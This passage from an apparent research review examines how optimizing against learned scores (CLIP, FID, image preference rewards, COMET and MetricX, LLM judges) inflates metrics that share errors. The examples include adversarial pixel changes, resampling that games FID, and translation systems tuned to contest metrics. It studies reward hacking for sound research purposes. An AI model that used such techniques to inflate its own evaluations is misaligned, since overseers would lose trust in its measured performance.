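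The difference in resolution weakens the comparison somewhat, because the enlarging step may have repaired or worsened flaws in the 64×64 images. The raters also saw each method at the guidance strength people had preferred (2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance), while the CLIP scores covered a range of strengths. Stronger CLIP guidance would presumably have looked worse to them.

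### Small changes that raise a CLIP score

Two other studies show how little a picture has to change for its CLIP score to rise. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) searched the inputs of an existing generator, BigGAN, for the one whose picture had the highest CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". Starting from a picture of a dog, the search raised the score, but the picture still showed a dog, in slightly different colors. When the search instead maximized the average CLIP score over randomly recolored, shifted, resized or partly covered copies of the picture, the dog soon turned into a white cat.

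The ordinary CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both searches, so no one could have told the cat from the recolored dog from that score alone. The second search is also evidence that optimizing a learned score can work, since the same CLIP network computed both objectives. Averaging over altered copies removes errors that depend on the exact pixels, but it would not remove an error that survives recoloring and resizing, such as a bias toward pretty pictures.

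Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, tested whether the CLIP score could be manipulated when used as a metric for image editing. They scored pictures that a system had edited to match a text, the same pictures unedited, and pure noise. The CLIP scores were 0.303, 0.274 and 0.203, which is the right order. They then altered the unedited pictures and the noise to raise their scores, changing no pixel value by more than 2/255, which is too little to notice. The unedited pictures now scored 0.355 and the noise 0.304, both above the genuine edits. A version of CLIP that Ganz and Elad had trained to resist such changes kept the three in the right order.

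An attack of this kind uses the gradient of one particular CLIP model, so it shows how large that model's error can get, but not that a second model makes the same error. GLIDE is better evidence on that point because the model that guided image generation and the model that scored the images had different weights.

Another of Ganz and Elad's experiments provides similar evidence. They generated pictures from noise by adjusting the pixels to raise the similarity to a text, using several of their retrained CLIP models as the reward. Two of these models had the same training and number of parameters (88 million) but different architectures. One was a ViT-B/32, like the CLIP model used as the metric, and the other was a ConvNeXt. The ViT's pictures reached a CLIP score of 34.5, the highest in a comparison that included much larger generators, while the ConvNeXt's reached 31.6. On a benchmark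 of prompts with several objects and attributes, however, the ViT's average was lower (0.376 against 0.398), and of the six categories it led clearly only in the one that the benchmark grades with CLIP. This is a single pair of models, and the ViT may have been worse at producing realistic pictures, but an error shared by the reward and the metric would produce this pattern.

### Lowering FID without better pictures

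For years researchers ranked image generators mainly by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. The features come from Inception-V3, a network that learned to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labeled collection, into 1,000 classes. Just before it assigns a class, the network describes each picture by 2,048 numbers. FID treats these numbers as normally distributed in each set and measures how far apart the two distributions are:

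FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where μᵣ and Σᵣ are the mean and covariance for the real pictures, μ_g and Σ_g are those for the generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better.

ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-V3 assigns portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, suspected that a set of generated faces could get a low FID by containing the right proportions of these classes. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, gave each face a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimize the FID of the weighted set. They then drew 50,000 faces using the weights as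 probabilities. Like best-of-n, this selects among outputs without changing the generator, but the score applies to the whole set.

They then computed the same distance with features from three other networks:

| Features | What the network learned from | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 (ordinary FID) | ImageNet photos with class labels | 5.30 | 1.78 | 66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photos with class labels | 6.11 | 3.85 | 37.0% |
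| SwAV | ImageNet photos without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | 12.7% |
| CLIP | Images and their captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | 4.3% |

Random samples from before and after the 60% improvement in FID looked much the same, and faces with obvious flaws were about as common among the images with the highest weights as among those with the lowest. An improvement that large would normally count as a breakthrough and should be visible to anyone.

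The ResNet-50 distance fell by more than a third even though ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have different architectures, so similar architecture is unlikely to be the main reason for the shared error. SwAV's standard network is also a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, but without the class labels, and its distance fell only a third as much. This suggests that the shared error comes from training to predict ImageNet's classes, which Inception-V3 and the ordinary ResNet-50 have in common and SwAV lacks. The CLIP result fits this explanation but adds less support, because CLIP differs from Inception-V3 in architecture, data and task.

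A simpler experiment by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Using only Inception-V3's top class for each face, they discarded generated faces until the class counts matched those of real photographs. FID fell by 11.3% and the ResNet-50 distance by 8.5%, but the SwAV and CLIP distances each fell by only 0.7%.

The networks' ranking by how much their distances fell varies by dataset. On pictures of cats, the full resampling method lowered the CLIP distance slightly more than the SwAV distance (10.7% against 9.4%). But on all five datasets, the ResNet-50 distance fell at least twice as much as either. Changing the formula while keeping the features did not reduce the effect of resampling. The Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the same Inception features with a different formula, fell by 87.5% on faces.

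A generator can also get an undeservedly good FID without anyone optimizing for it. Projected FastGAN is trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. This discriminator uses features from EfficientNet, a network trained on ImageNet's classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 at about the same FID and similar variety, and found many more distorted faces among Projected FastGAN's pictures. An earlier study by its developers had also found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces. The distance in CLIP features was consistent with this preference, at about 40% lower for StyleGAN2, so CLIP features can reflect a large difference in quality. Projected FastGAN's FID was probably too favorable because the discriminator passed information about ImageNet's classes to the generator, which then reproduced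 the features that FID measures.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run, and say that when adjusting a generator's settings improves FID, the images usually improve too. FID is less reliable for comparing generators built or trained in different ways, because one may happen to reproduce the accidental classes better.

### Tuning on today's preference scores

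The preference scores in current use provide a more direct test, since developers optimize them on purpose. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune Janus-Pro, an open image generator. They tried three rewards in separate runs: the preference score HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt. Another run combined HPS and Grounding DINO.

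When HPS was the reward, HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while the Grounding DINO and ORM scores fell. In the larger version of Janus-Pro, tuning on Grounding DINO also raised the ORM score. Grounding DINO is an object detector and ORM is a vision-language model, but both measure whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. PickScore did not rise consistently under any reward, including HPS.

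In the example that opened the first section, PickScore was the reward and HPSv2 the metric. Here the roles were reversed, and PickScore mostly did not rise with HPS. HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic score all depend on CLIP, so a common backbone is not enough to make two scores rise together. The aesthetic score may have risen because tuning on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colors, which an aesthetic score could easily reward. PickScore was trained on different people's choices and may reward such colors less. Its failure to rise is a useful warning, even though a rise would have proved little because the metrics are related.

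It is less clear whether the pictures got worse. Hong and colleagues describe the outcome as reward hacking, but they also had GPT-4o grade the generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world:

| Generator | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, tuned on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
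| Janus-Pro-7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, tuned on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |

Tuning the small generator on HPS improved all three grades, whereas tuning the large one improved only aesthetics and made realism clearly worse. A plausible explanation is that the large generator had fewer faults that HPS could detect. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, but it is not built on CLIP, so its grades are better evidence of real improvement than the aesthetic score is.

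### A fault that scores with different backbones miss

Hong and colleagues found flaws such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head in their images whichever reward they used. To test whether the scores reflect such artifacts, they collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same prompt, in which people had marked one image as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. A score got one point for each pair in which it rated the clean image higher and half a point for each tie, so random guessing would average 0.50 per pair.

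| Score | Type of model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | Vision-language model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | Vision-language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | Vision-language model | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
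| Aesthetic score | CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | Image-quality network | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish two kinds of failure. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly fail to detect artifacts. They gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs, but when the scores differed, they were right about three times in four. The aesthetic score and MANIQA rated the flawed image higher in about 60% of the 202 pairs, which is more than chance would explain. A generator tuned on either of these two could raise its score by producing artifacts, at least if the flawed images in this test resemble what tuning produces.

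Both kinds of failure matter when one of these scores is the reward and another is the metric. In the previous section's formal model, any part of quality that both scores leave out is a shared error, even if neither favors the flaw. Replacing a CLIP-based metric with a vision-language model would change the backbone, but the new metric might still miss the bent rackets.

The cause may be what the models learned to predict more than what they can represent. Hong and colleagues asked an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts. After they refined the question's wording with about 200 labeled examples, the model reached an accuracy of 0.80. None of the existing rewards meaningfully raised this new score during tuning. Adding the score to HPS as a second reward for the large generator raised GPT-4o's grade for realism from 0.475 to 0.661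 but lowered the grade for aesthetics from 0.653 to 0.582.

### Same preference data, different backbones

Reward models usually differ in both preference data and backbone, which makes it hard to know which of them an error comes from. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the same mixture of human choices as HPSv3 but with a different backbone. They replaced HPSv3's vision-language model with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator, and read the score from the generator's internal features.

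The two rewards predict human choices about equally well. DiT-Reward was right on 85.6% of choices in HPD v2 and 77.6% in HPDv3, against 85.4% and 76.9% for HPSv3. Yang and colleagues then used each one to tune a copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by reinforcement learning, with the same prompts and settings. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash graded the pictures for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaged over 18 checkpoints, the overall grades were:

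| Generator | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Tuned on HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Tuned on DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

Both judges graded the generator tuned on DiT-Reward higher than the one tuned on HPSv3 at every checkpoint. The HPSv3-tuned generator's average grade was close to the untuned generator's, and slightly below it with GPT-5 as the judge. These averages include late checkpoints, when both tuned generators were getting worse.

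In both runs, the decline became visible around step 1,020. Faces and objects turned stiffly toward the viewer, invented details piled up, and the pictures drifted toward one style at the expense of the prompt. Other faults depended on the reward. HPSv3 led to excessive saturation and contrast, with implausible colors and shapes, while DiT-Reward led to muted colors, out-of-place faces, and a weaker match to the prompt. The DiT-Reward score was still rising after the outside judges' grades had peaked.

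The faults that differ between the two runs probably come from the backbone, since nearly everything else was the same. The faults both runs share could come from the preference data, but they could also come from the generator or the training method, which were the same in both runs and could each push pictures toward a single style. Separating these causes would require tuning the same generator on a reward with the same backbone but entirely different preference data. The experiment suggests that an HPSv3 score would detect some of the damage from tuning on DiT-Reward, such as the weaker match to the prompt, but miss some of the rest. Yang and colleagues used language-model judges throughout, so we also don't know how much people would have minded either set of faults.

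### When a gain carries over to other metrics

Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, provide a good test of whether pictures are better when tuning on one preference score also raises several others. Their method resembles Naïve PAINE from the first section, in which a small predictor picks the most promising of 100 starting noises. They trained predictors on HPSv2 or PickScore and scored the resulting pictures with HPSv2, HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward.

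In one test, Kim and Mills used predictors trained on HPSv2 to choose noises for 100 prompts and compared the pictures with those from ordinary noises. Depending on the design of the predictor, HPSv2 rose for 52 to 58 of the prompts, HPSv3 for 54 to 61, PickScore for 50 to 56, and ImageReward for only 39 to 43. They conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore are better training targets than ImageReward, because gains on them more often carry over to other metrics.

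One of two possible explanations for the result is that HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore agree because all three detect a real improvement, and ImageReward is less reliable. This has some support, since ImageReward predicted 74.0% of the human choices in HPD v2, fewer than PickScore or HPSv2.

Alternatively, HPSv2, PickScore and HPSv3 may agree partly because they share errors, in which case ImageReward is the metric that deserves attention. HPSv2 and PickScore have the same CLIP backbone. HPSv3 has a different one, but according to Yang and colleagues, its training data include a filtered part of HPD v2 and a sample of Pick-a-Pic, the datasets behind HPSv2 and PickScore. The artifact test gives this explanation some support, since ImageReward did best in it and HPS did little better than chance. Poor accuracy alone would not explain ImageReward's results, because random noise in a score would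 pull the number of improved prompts toward 50, not below it.

The pattern of agreement fits common descent a little better. With the predictor that did best in this test, HPSv2 rose for 58 prompts and PickScore for 56. If these rises were independent, both scores would have risen on about 32 prompts, but both rose on 41. PickScore and ImageReward both rose on 27 prompts, compared with an expected 24. But scores that measure quality more accurately would also agree more often, so these counts are inconclusive.

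These counts are also too small to be strong evidence. With 100 prompts, chance alone moves each count by about 5, so both 58 and 43 improved prompts are compatible with no effect. Kim and Mills's averages over larger and more varied tests suggest a real improvement. The same predictor design raised the average ImageReward score in seven of eight combinations of generator and training target, as often as it raised PickScore.

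Whatever its source, the improvement was tiny. Average PickScore rose by at most 0.07 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a 51.8% chance that a person would choose the new picture over the ordinary one, and an experimenter would need about 3,000 human comparisons to distinguish this from a coin toss. Human evaluation of such small effects is expensive, so researchers have a strong incentive to rely on agreement among metrics. But a small error shared by those metrics could account for the entire gain.

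### When people judge the results

Human raters have confirmed larger gains. Raters preferred images made with CLIP guidance to those made without guidance, and raters in Kirstain and colleagues' study preferred images selected by PickScore to ordinary images.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes from Arena, a company whose website shows people two pictures from unnamed models and asks which is better. The team trained a preference reward on about 5 million of these votes and used it, along with other rewards, to tune FLUX.2-dev, a strong open image generator. In new blind votes, the generator's rating rose 69 Elo points, from 1,133 ± 14 to 1,202 ± 13. On the usual Elo scale, the tuned version would win about 60% of comparisons with the original. The same method raised the rating of Ideogram-4, which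 started out stronger, by only about 20 points.

When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone or on their Arena reward alone, the reward kept rising while quality "quickly saturates and then degrades". They therefore added a checklist for each prompt, with questions about whether the requested content was present and, where the prompt called for it, whether anything unwanted appeared. They also wrote detectors for known exploits, such as unrequested garbled text or photographic realism when the prompt asked for a cartoon. If a detector found an exploit, the image lost any positive preference reward, but avoiding exploits added no reward, so the generator had little to gain from learning to satisfy the detectors.

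Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, suggest why such a decline may escape notice. The exact solution to the usual tuning objective only changes how often the generator produces pictures it could already make. The practical methods for current generators alter the path from noise to picture, and Han and colleagues prove that under certain conditions even a small update moves the result outside the range of pictures the generator could originally make. With a narrow reward, such as one that checks only whether the text in a picture is correct, the damage to everything else is easy to see. They argue that a reward like PickScore, which responds to the whole picture, keeps the results looking respectable, so the drift can stay hidden while the score rises. Their clearest demonstration uses a toy problem, and it is still uncertain how often this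 happens with real images.

Votes from people were especially valuable in Ban and colleagues' project because the learned parts of their system share a model. The Arena reward is built on the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B, and the same model, without the preference training, answers the checklist questions and runs the detectors. An error in Qwen3.6-27B could therefore have affected both the reward and its safeguards. New votes on the finished pictures don't depend on that model, so such an error cannot have inflated the 69 points. The voters' habits could still have inflated them, because the reward learned from the choices of people who use the same website. If these people tend to favor pictures that are striking at a quick look, both the reward and the rating would reflect that, and a more careful comparison might show a smaller gain.

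## Evidence from machine translation

Machine translation is the best-documented case of related rewards and metrics. The field has many learned metrics, but researchers use the same few to improve systems and to grade them. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues point out in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that most of these metrics come out of the benchmarks of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), so even metrics from rival companies share much of their training data. WMT also runs a yearly contest in which people rate the competing systems' translations, and researchers can compare the metrics with these ratings.

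COMET is a neural network that takes the source text, a translation and a human reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. BLEURT predicts a rating from the translation and the reference alone. Google's MetricX predicts error points, so lower scores are better. chrF has no learned parts and measures how many short character sequences the translation shares with the reference. Quality-estimation (QE) metrics, such as CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, need no reference. XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, works with or without a reference.

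### Choosing a translation with a metric

A language model usually translates by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples n candidate translations y₁ to yₙ and uses a metric u to choose among them. There is no human reference at this point, so the procedure treats each candidate in turn as if it were the reference and scores all the candidates against it. It then returns the candidate with the highest average score:

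chosen translation = the yᵢ that maximizes (1/n) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a form of best-of-n in which the reward is a candidate's average score against the whole pool, so twenty candidates require 400 scores. If the samples reflect how likely each translation is to be right, the candidate with the highest average has the smallest expected loss, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. Quality estimation (QE) decoding is ordinary best-of-n with a QE metric as the reward.

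### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for cases where developers tune and evaluate a system with the same metric or with related ones. Normally a metric M computes a score M(x, h(x), r) from the source x, the system's output h(x) and the reference r. Under interference the score becomes

M(x, h(x; M′), r)

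where M′ is the metric that influenced the output, either M itself or a related metric. Interference is direct when M′ chooses among outputs at run time, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when M′ affects the model's weights, for example through the choice of training data or through preference tuning.

To test indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples at random or took the ones that a QE metric scored highest. The resulting models scored as follows from English to Chinese:

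| Training examples chosen by | CometKiwi | XCOMET (no reference) | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

On each QE metric, the model trained on data selected by that metric scored highest, so a developer who evaluated with only one metric would always conclude that it was the best filter. But most scores rose with every filter, so filtering probably helped.

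Pombal and colleagues report similar conclusions for the other language pairs, though the results are less tidy. For German to English, selecting data with XCOMET or MetricX-QE gave a worse score than random selection, even on the metric used to select the data. Selecting the top 0.8% of a pool may favor very short, easy sentences, since *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that QE metrics tend to report nonexistent errors as translations get longer. CometKiwi's selection, by contrast, improved scores on all nine metrics in all four language pairs. In every pair except English to Chinese, it even beat XCOMET's and MetricX-QE's selections on those two metrics. This is fairly good evidence of a real gain, because any interference would have favored the other two models.

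### What happens when a metric picks the output

For direct interference, Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2, a language model specialized in translation. Its 7-billion-parameter version produced 20 candidates for each source text, and MBR decoding chose among them. From English to Chinese, the scores were:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET (with reference) | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
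|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Choosing by COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point, while BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell by 3.5 points. Pombal and colleagues cite an earlier calibration in which a gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but they doubt that this holds under interference.

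The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT was an exception. From English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, selecting translations by either metric raised scores on the other and on the rest of the learned metrics. chrF still fell in all three pairs, but only by 0.6 to 1.8 points. A researcher who ignored chrF would have seen MBR decoding improve every score in these pairs.

The fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse, because chrF gives no credit for a good synonym that the reference translator did not use. Sampling may also account for part of the drop. The baseline is greedy decoding, and the wording of even a randomly drawn candidate would probably be further from the reference than the greedy translation is.

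### The distortion in individual translations

Pombal and colleagues next compared the scores of individual translations. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 to the 70-billion-parameter version, both with greedy decoding, improved translations without using a metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of these translations. When the improvement came from MBR decoding with COMET, the two scores moved in the same direction for about 63% of translations, and COMET rose while chrF fell for roughly a third.

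A straight line fitted to the changes shows the distortion more clearly. COMET rose by almost 2 points on average even when chrF did not change. By the same calibration, a lead of that size would ordinarily mean that people prefer the system 95% of the time.

When BLEURT selected the translations, COMET again rose where chrF showed no change, though by less. Interference from BLEURT affected COMET, whose scores were too high given how far chrF had dropped. This is not visible in the averages alone, because average COMET fell slightly under BLEURT selection, from 87.22 to 87.06. COMET and BLEURT have a correlation of 0.75 across ordinary translations of the same source, which Pombal and colleagues attribute to similar training data and architectures.

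Because chrF might miss real improvements, they repeated the comparison with human ratings from WMT's 2024 contest. The larger Tower-v2 had entered with COMET-based MBR decoding, and GPT-4 was the system without interference. They compared both with four other systems that had not used COMET. For the same lead over those systems in human ratings, Tower-v2 tended to have a larger lead in COMET than GPT-4 did. This is better evidence of a shared error than the chrF result, but Tower-v2 and GPT-4 differ in more than their decoding, and COMET may favor Tower-v2's style even without MBR.

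### Whether people prefer the chosen translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 candidate translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with 17 metrics, one at a time or in combination. For 400 passages in each of six language pairs, human raters marked errors using professional-style annotation, which gave each translation between 0 and 25 error points. The same rater judged all the translations of a given passage, so differences in strictness between raters cancel out.

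| Decoding | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF | Human error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| QE decoding with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 1.77 |
| MetricX-QE, then MetricX | 0.66 | 85.6 | 50.7 | 1.53 |
| Average rank over a broad set of metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 1.27 |

(The automatic scores are averages over 14 language pairs, including the six that people rated.)

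XCOMET-XXL was not used in any of these selections, and its score rose by about 2 to 3 points in all four, even when people judged the translations to be worse. They found 16% more error in the translations chosen by MetricX-QE than in the greedy ones, and 16% less in those chosen by average rank. Both differences were statistically significant.

The successful and unsuccessful combinations differ in how closely their metrics are related. The unsuccessful one first kept the 32 candidates with the best MetricX-QE scores and then applied MBR decoding with MetricX, so both steps relied on closely related models. The successful one ranked all 128 candidates separately by many metrics, including chrF, and chose the candidate with the best average rank. A version without chrF and similar overlap metrics did almost as well, at 1.28 error points, so a varied set of learned metrics was enough.

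In an example from Kovacs and colleagues, a seller in a Chinese text says that an item has not shipped yet, but MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 10 error points for inaccuracy, and CometKiwi and COMET scored it below the greedy translation. MBR decoding with a metric like MetricX compares candidates only with one another and ignores the source, so it can choose a fluent mistake that appears in many candidates.

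The breakdown by error type suggests that single metrics can still improve style, terminology and local convention. With MetricX, errors in these categories fell from 0.43 to 0.30 points, but accuracy errors rose from 0.80 to 0.98. Kovacs and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people did prefer translations chosen by a single metric to greedy ones. They suggest that those gains came from better fluency and style, where newer language models have less room to improve. Gains on the same metric can therefore stop reflecting real improvements as translation systems get better.

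### Correcting the interfering metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It learns to predict the interfering metric from other metrics, using translations that no metric influenced. For the 2024 contest, they trained a random forest (an average of many small decision trees) on Tower-v2's greedy translations to predict COMET from chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. They then replaced the actual COMET scores with its predictions. If MBR decoding had raised COMET by more than the other metrics predicted, the replacement scores would exclude the excess.

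They tested the corrected scores on comparisons between Tower-v2 with MBR decoding and the other systems in 11 language pairs. For each comparison, let pₕ be the p-value for the hypothesis that people prefer the first system, and pₘ the corresponding p-value for the metric. The measure of success is the average of

1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

This is 1 when the human and metric verdicts match with equal confidence, and 0 when they are opposite and both certain.

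| Score | All comparisons | Comparisons with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.685 |

The correction made practically no difference over all comparisons and a small difference against the strong systems (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). XCOMET and MetricX both did slightly worse than COMET, so switching to either would not have helped. The best of 18 MINTADJUST variants reached 0.866 over all comparisons by using only metrics that need a reference. Much of that improvement came from the choice of metrics, since averaging the same metrics on a common scale gave 0.846.

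The weakness of this correction is that the other metrics may contain the same error, as Pombal and colleagues acknowledge. As with a panel of judges, combining many related metrics cancels the errors specific to each but not the shared one. In the running example from the second section, such a correction would lower the reward's gain under best-of-16 from 2.50 to 1.87, still well above the 1.25 gain in quality.

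The results for individual languages fit this account. In comparisons with the strong systems, COMET, XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi all scored above 0.98 for English to Czech and English to Russian. These metrics favored Tower-v2, so people evidently did too. But all four scored 0.30 for English to Japanese and about 0.2 for Japanese to Chinese, which means they favored, with high confidence, a system that people mostly rated lower. MINTADJUST raised these scores only to 0.32 and 0.27.

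chrF scored 0.70 and 0.79 in the two cases where the learned metrics failed, but below 0.04 for Czech and Russian. A metric can be unrelated to the reward and still be too inaccurate to replace it. Nor is chrF entirely unrelated to the other metrics, because many of them use the same reference. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, put controlled errors into references and found that none of eight metrics, learned or not, detected wrong names. Such errors reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs that nine translation systems form. MBR decoding cannot exploit a mistake in a reference that it never uses, but the mistake can make metrics agree with one another for a bad reason.

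### Systems tuned to metrics in the WMT contest

The 2025 contest provided a larger test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that 11 of the 36 teams used MBR decoding. For most languages, the organizers' automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined XCOMET-XL, MetricX, CometKiwi-XL and an LLM judge, GEMBA, run with two different language models. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) had warned that such a ranking might favor systems that use metrics to select their output, and said that human ratings would replace it.

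One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in AutoRank for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA run on the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used a smaller XCOMET and ran GEMBA on other language models, so its metrics were nominally held out but closely related to the rewards. In the human ratings, the system tied for first in only two of those 15 pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. For English to Japanese, it ranked between 8th and 12th.

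It was still a good system. It won in 10 language pairs among open models with at most 20 billion parameters, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro got higher human ratings from English to Russian and from English to Czech. But without ratings of the same model before its reinforcement learning, nobody can tell how much of its quality came from training on the metrics.

The contest does contain one useful before-and-after comparison. The organizers entered Command A, a large language model, in its ordinary form, and a team entered a version of the same model, CommandA-WMT, that it had preference-tuned for translation and combined with MBR decoding. People rated both in eight language pairs. Leaving out English to Maasai, where every system's translations were nearly unusable, the results were:

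| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary (1 is best) | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, ordinary | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
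| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

(The Korean figures count error points, so closer to zero is better. The other human scores run from 0 to 100.)

AutoRank improved in all seven language pairs and the human score improved in five, although the improvements for Italian and Korean are too small to be reliable. A better AutoRank was therefore some evidence of better translations, but the size of the AutoRank improvement was a poor predictor of the change in the human score. AutoRank improved by 4.5 places for Egyptian Arabic, where the human score fell by more than half, and by only 3.3 places for Czech to Ukrainian, where the human score rose.

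The collapse probably happened because the tuned model wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues saw this in many systems and note that QE metrics usually receive no information about the target language. Shy-hunyuan-MT also came first in AutoRank for this pair, but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100.

WMT also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, so a good system that the metrics scored too low might never have reached the raters. For the 2026 contest, WMT planned to have people evaluate every entry except obvious outliers.

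## Evidence from language-model judges and reward models

COMET and related metrics share errors partly because they learned from much the same human ratings. Chatbot developers often use an LLM judge, an ordinary language model without that kind of training, prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Two language models from different companies may share no weights or embeddings, but if the first labels the second's preference data or writes the answers it learns from, the first model's preferences enter the second's training. A metric based on the first model, or on a related model, then rewards those preferences.

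In a common pipeline of 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 both supplied the preference ratings used for training and judged the tuned models. For example, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO to tune Tülu 2 on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset containing GPT-4's ratings of answers from many other models. Tülu 2 then appeared on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by GPT-4. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that AlpacaEval 2.0 and two other benchmarks judged by GPT-4 also list models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on the output of GPT models.

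The same overlap now occurs in tests of the judges themselves. RewardBench 2 checks whether a reward model or LLM judge prefers the right answer. Kohli (2026) notes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that language models supplied the labels in several of the benchmark's categories. For factual questions, the label is a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude, so a judge from either model family can score well by repeating an error that a related model made when labeling.

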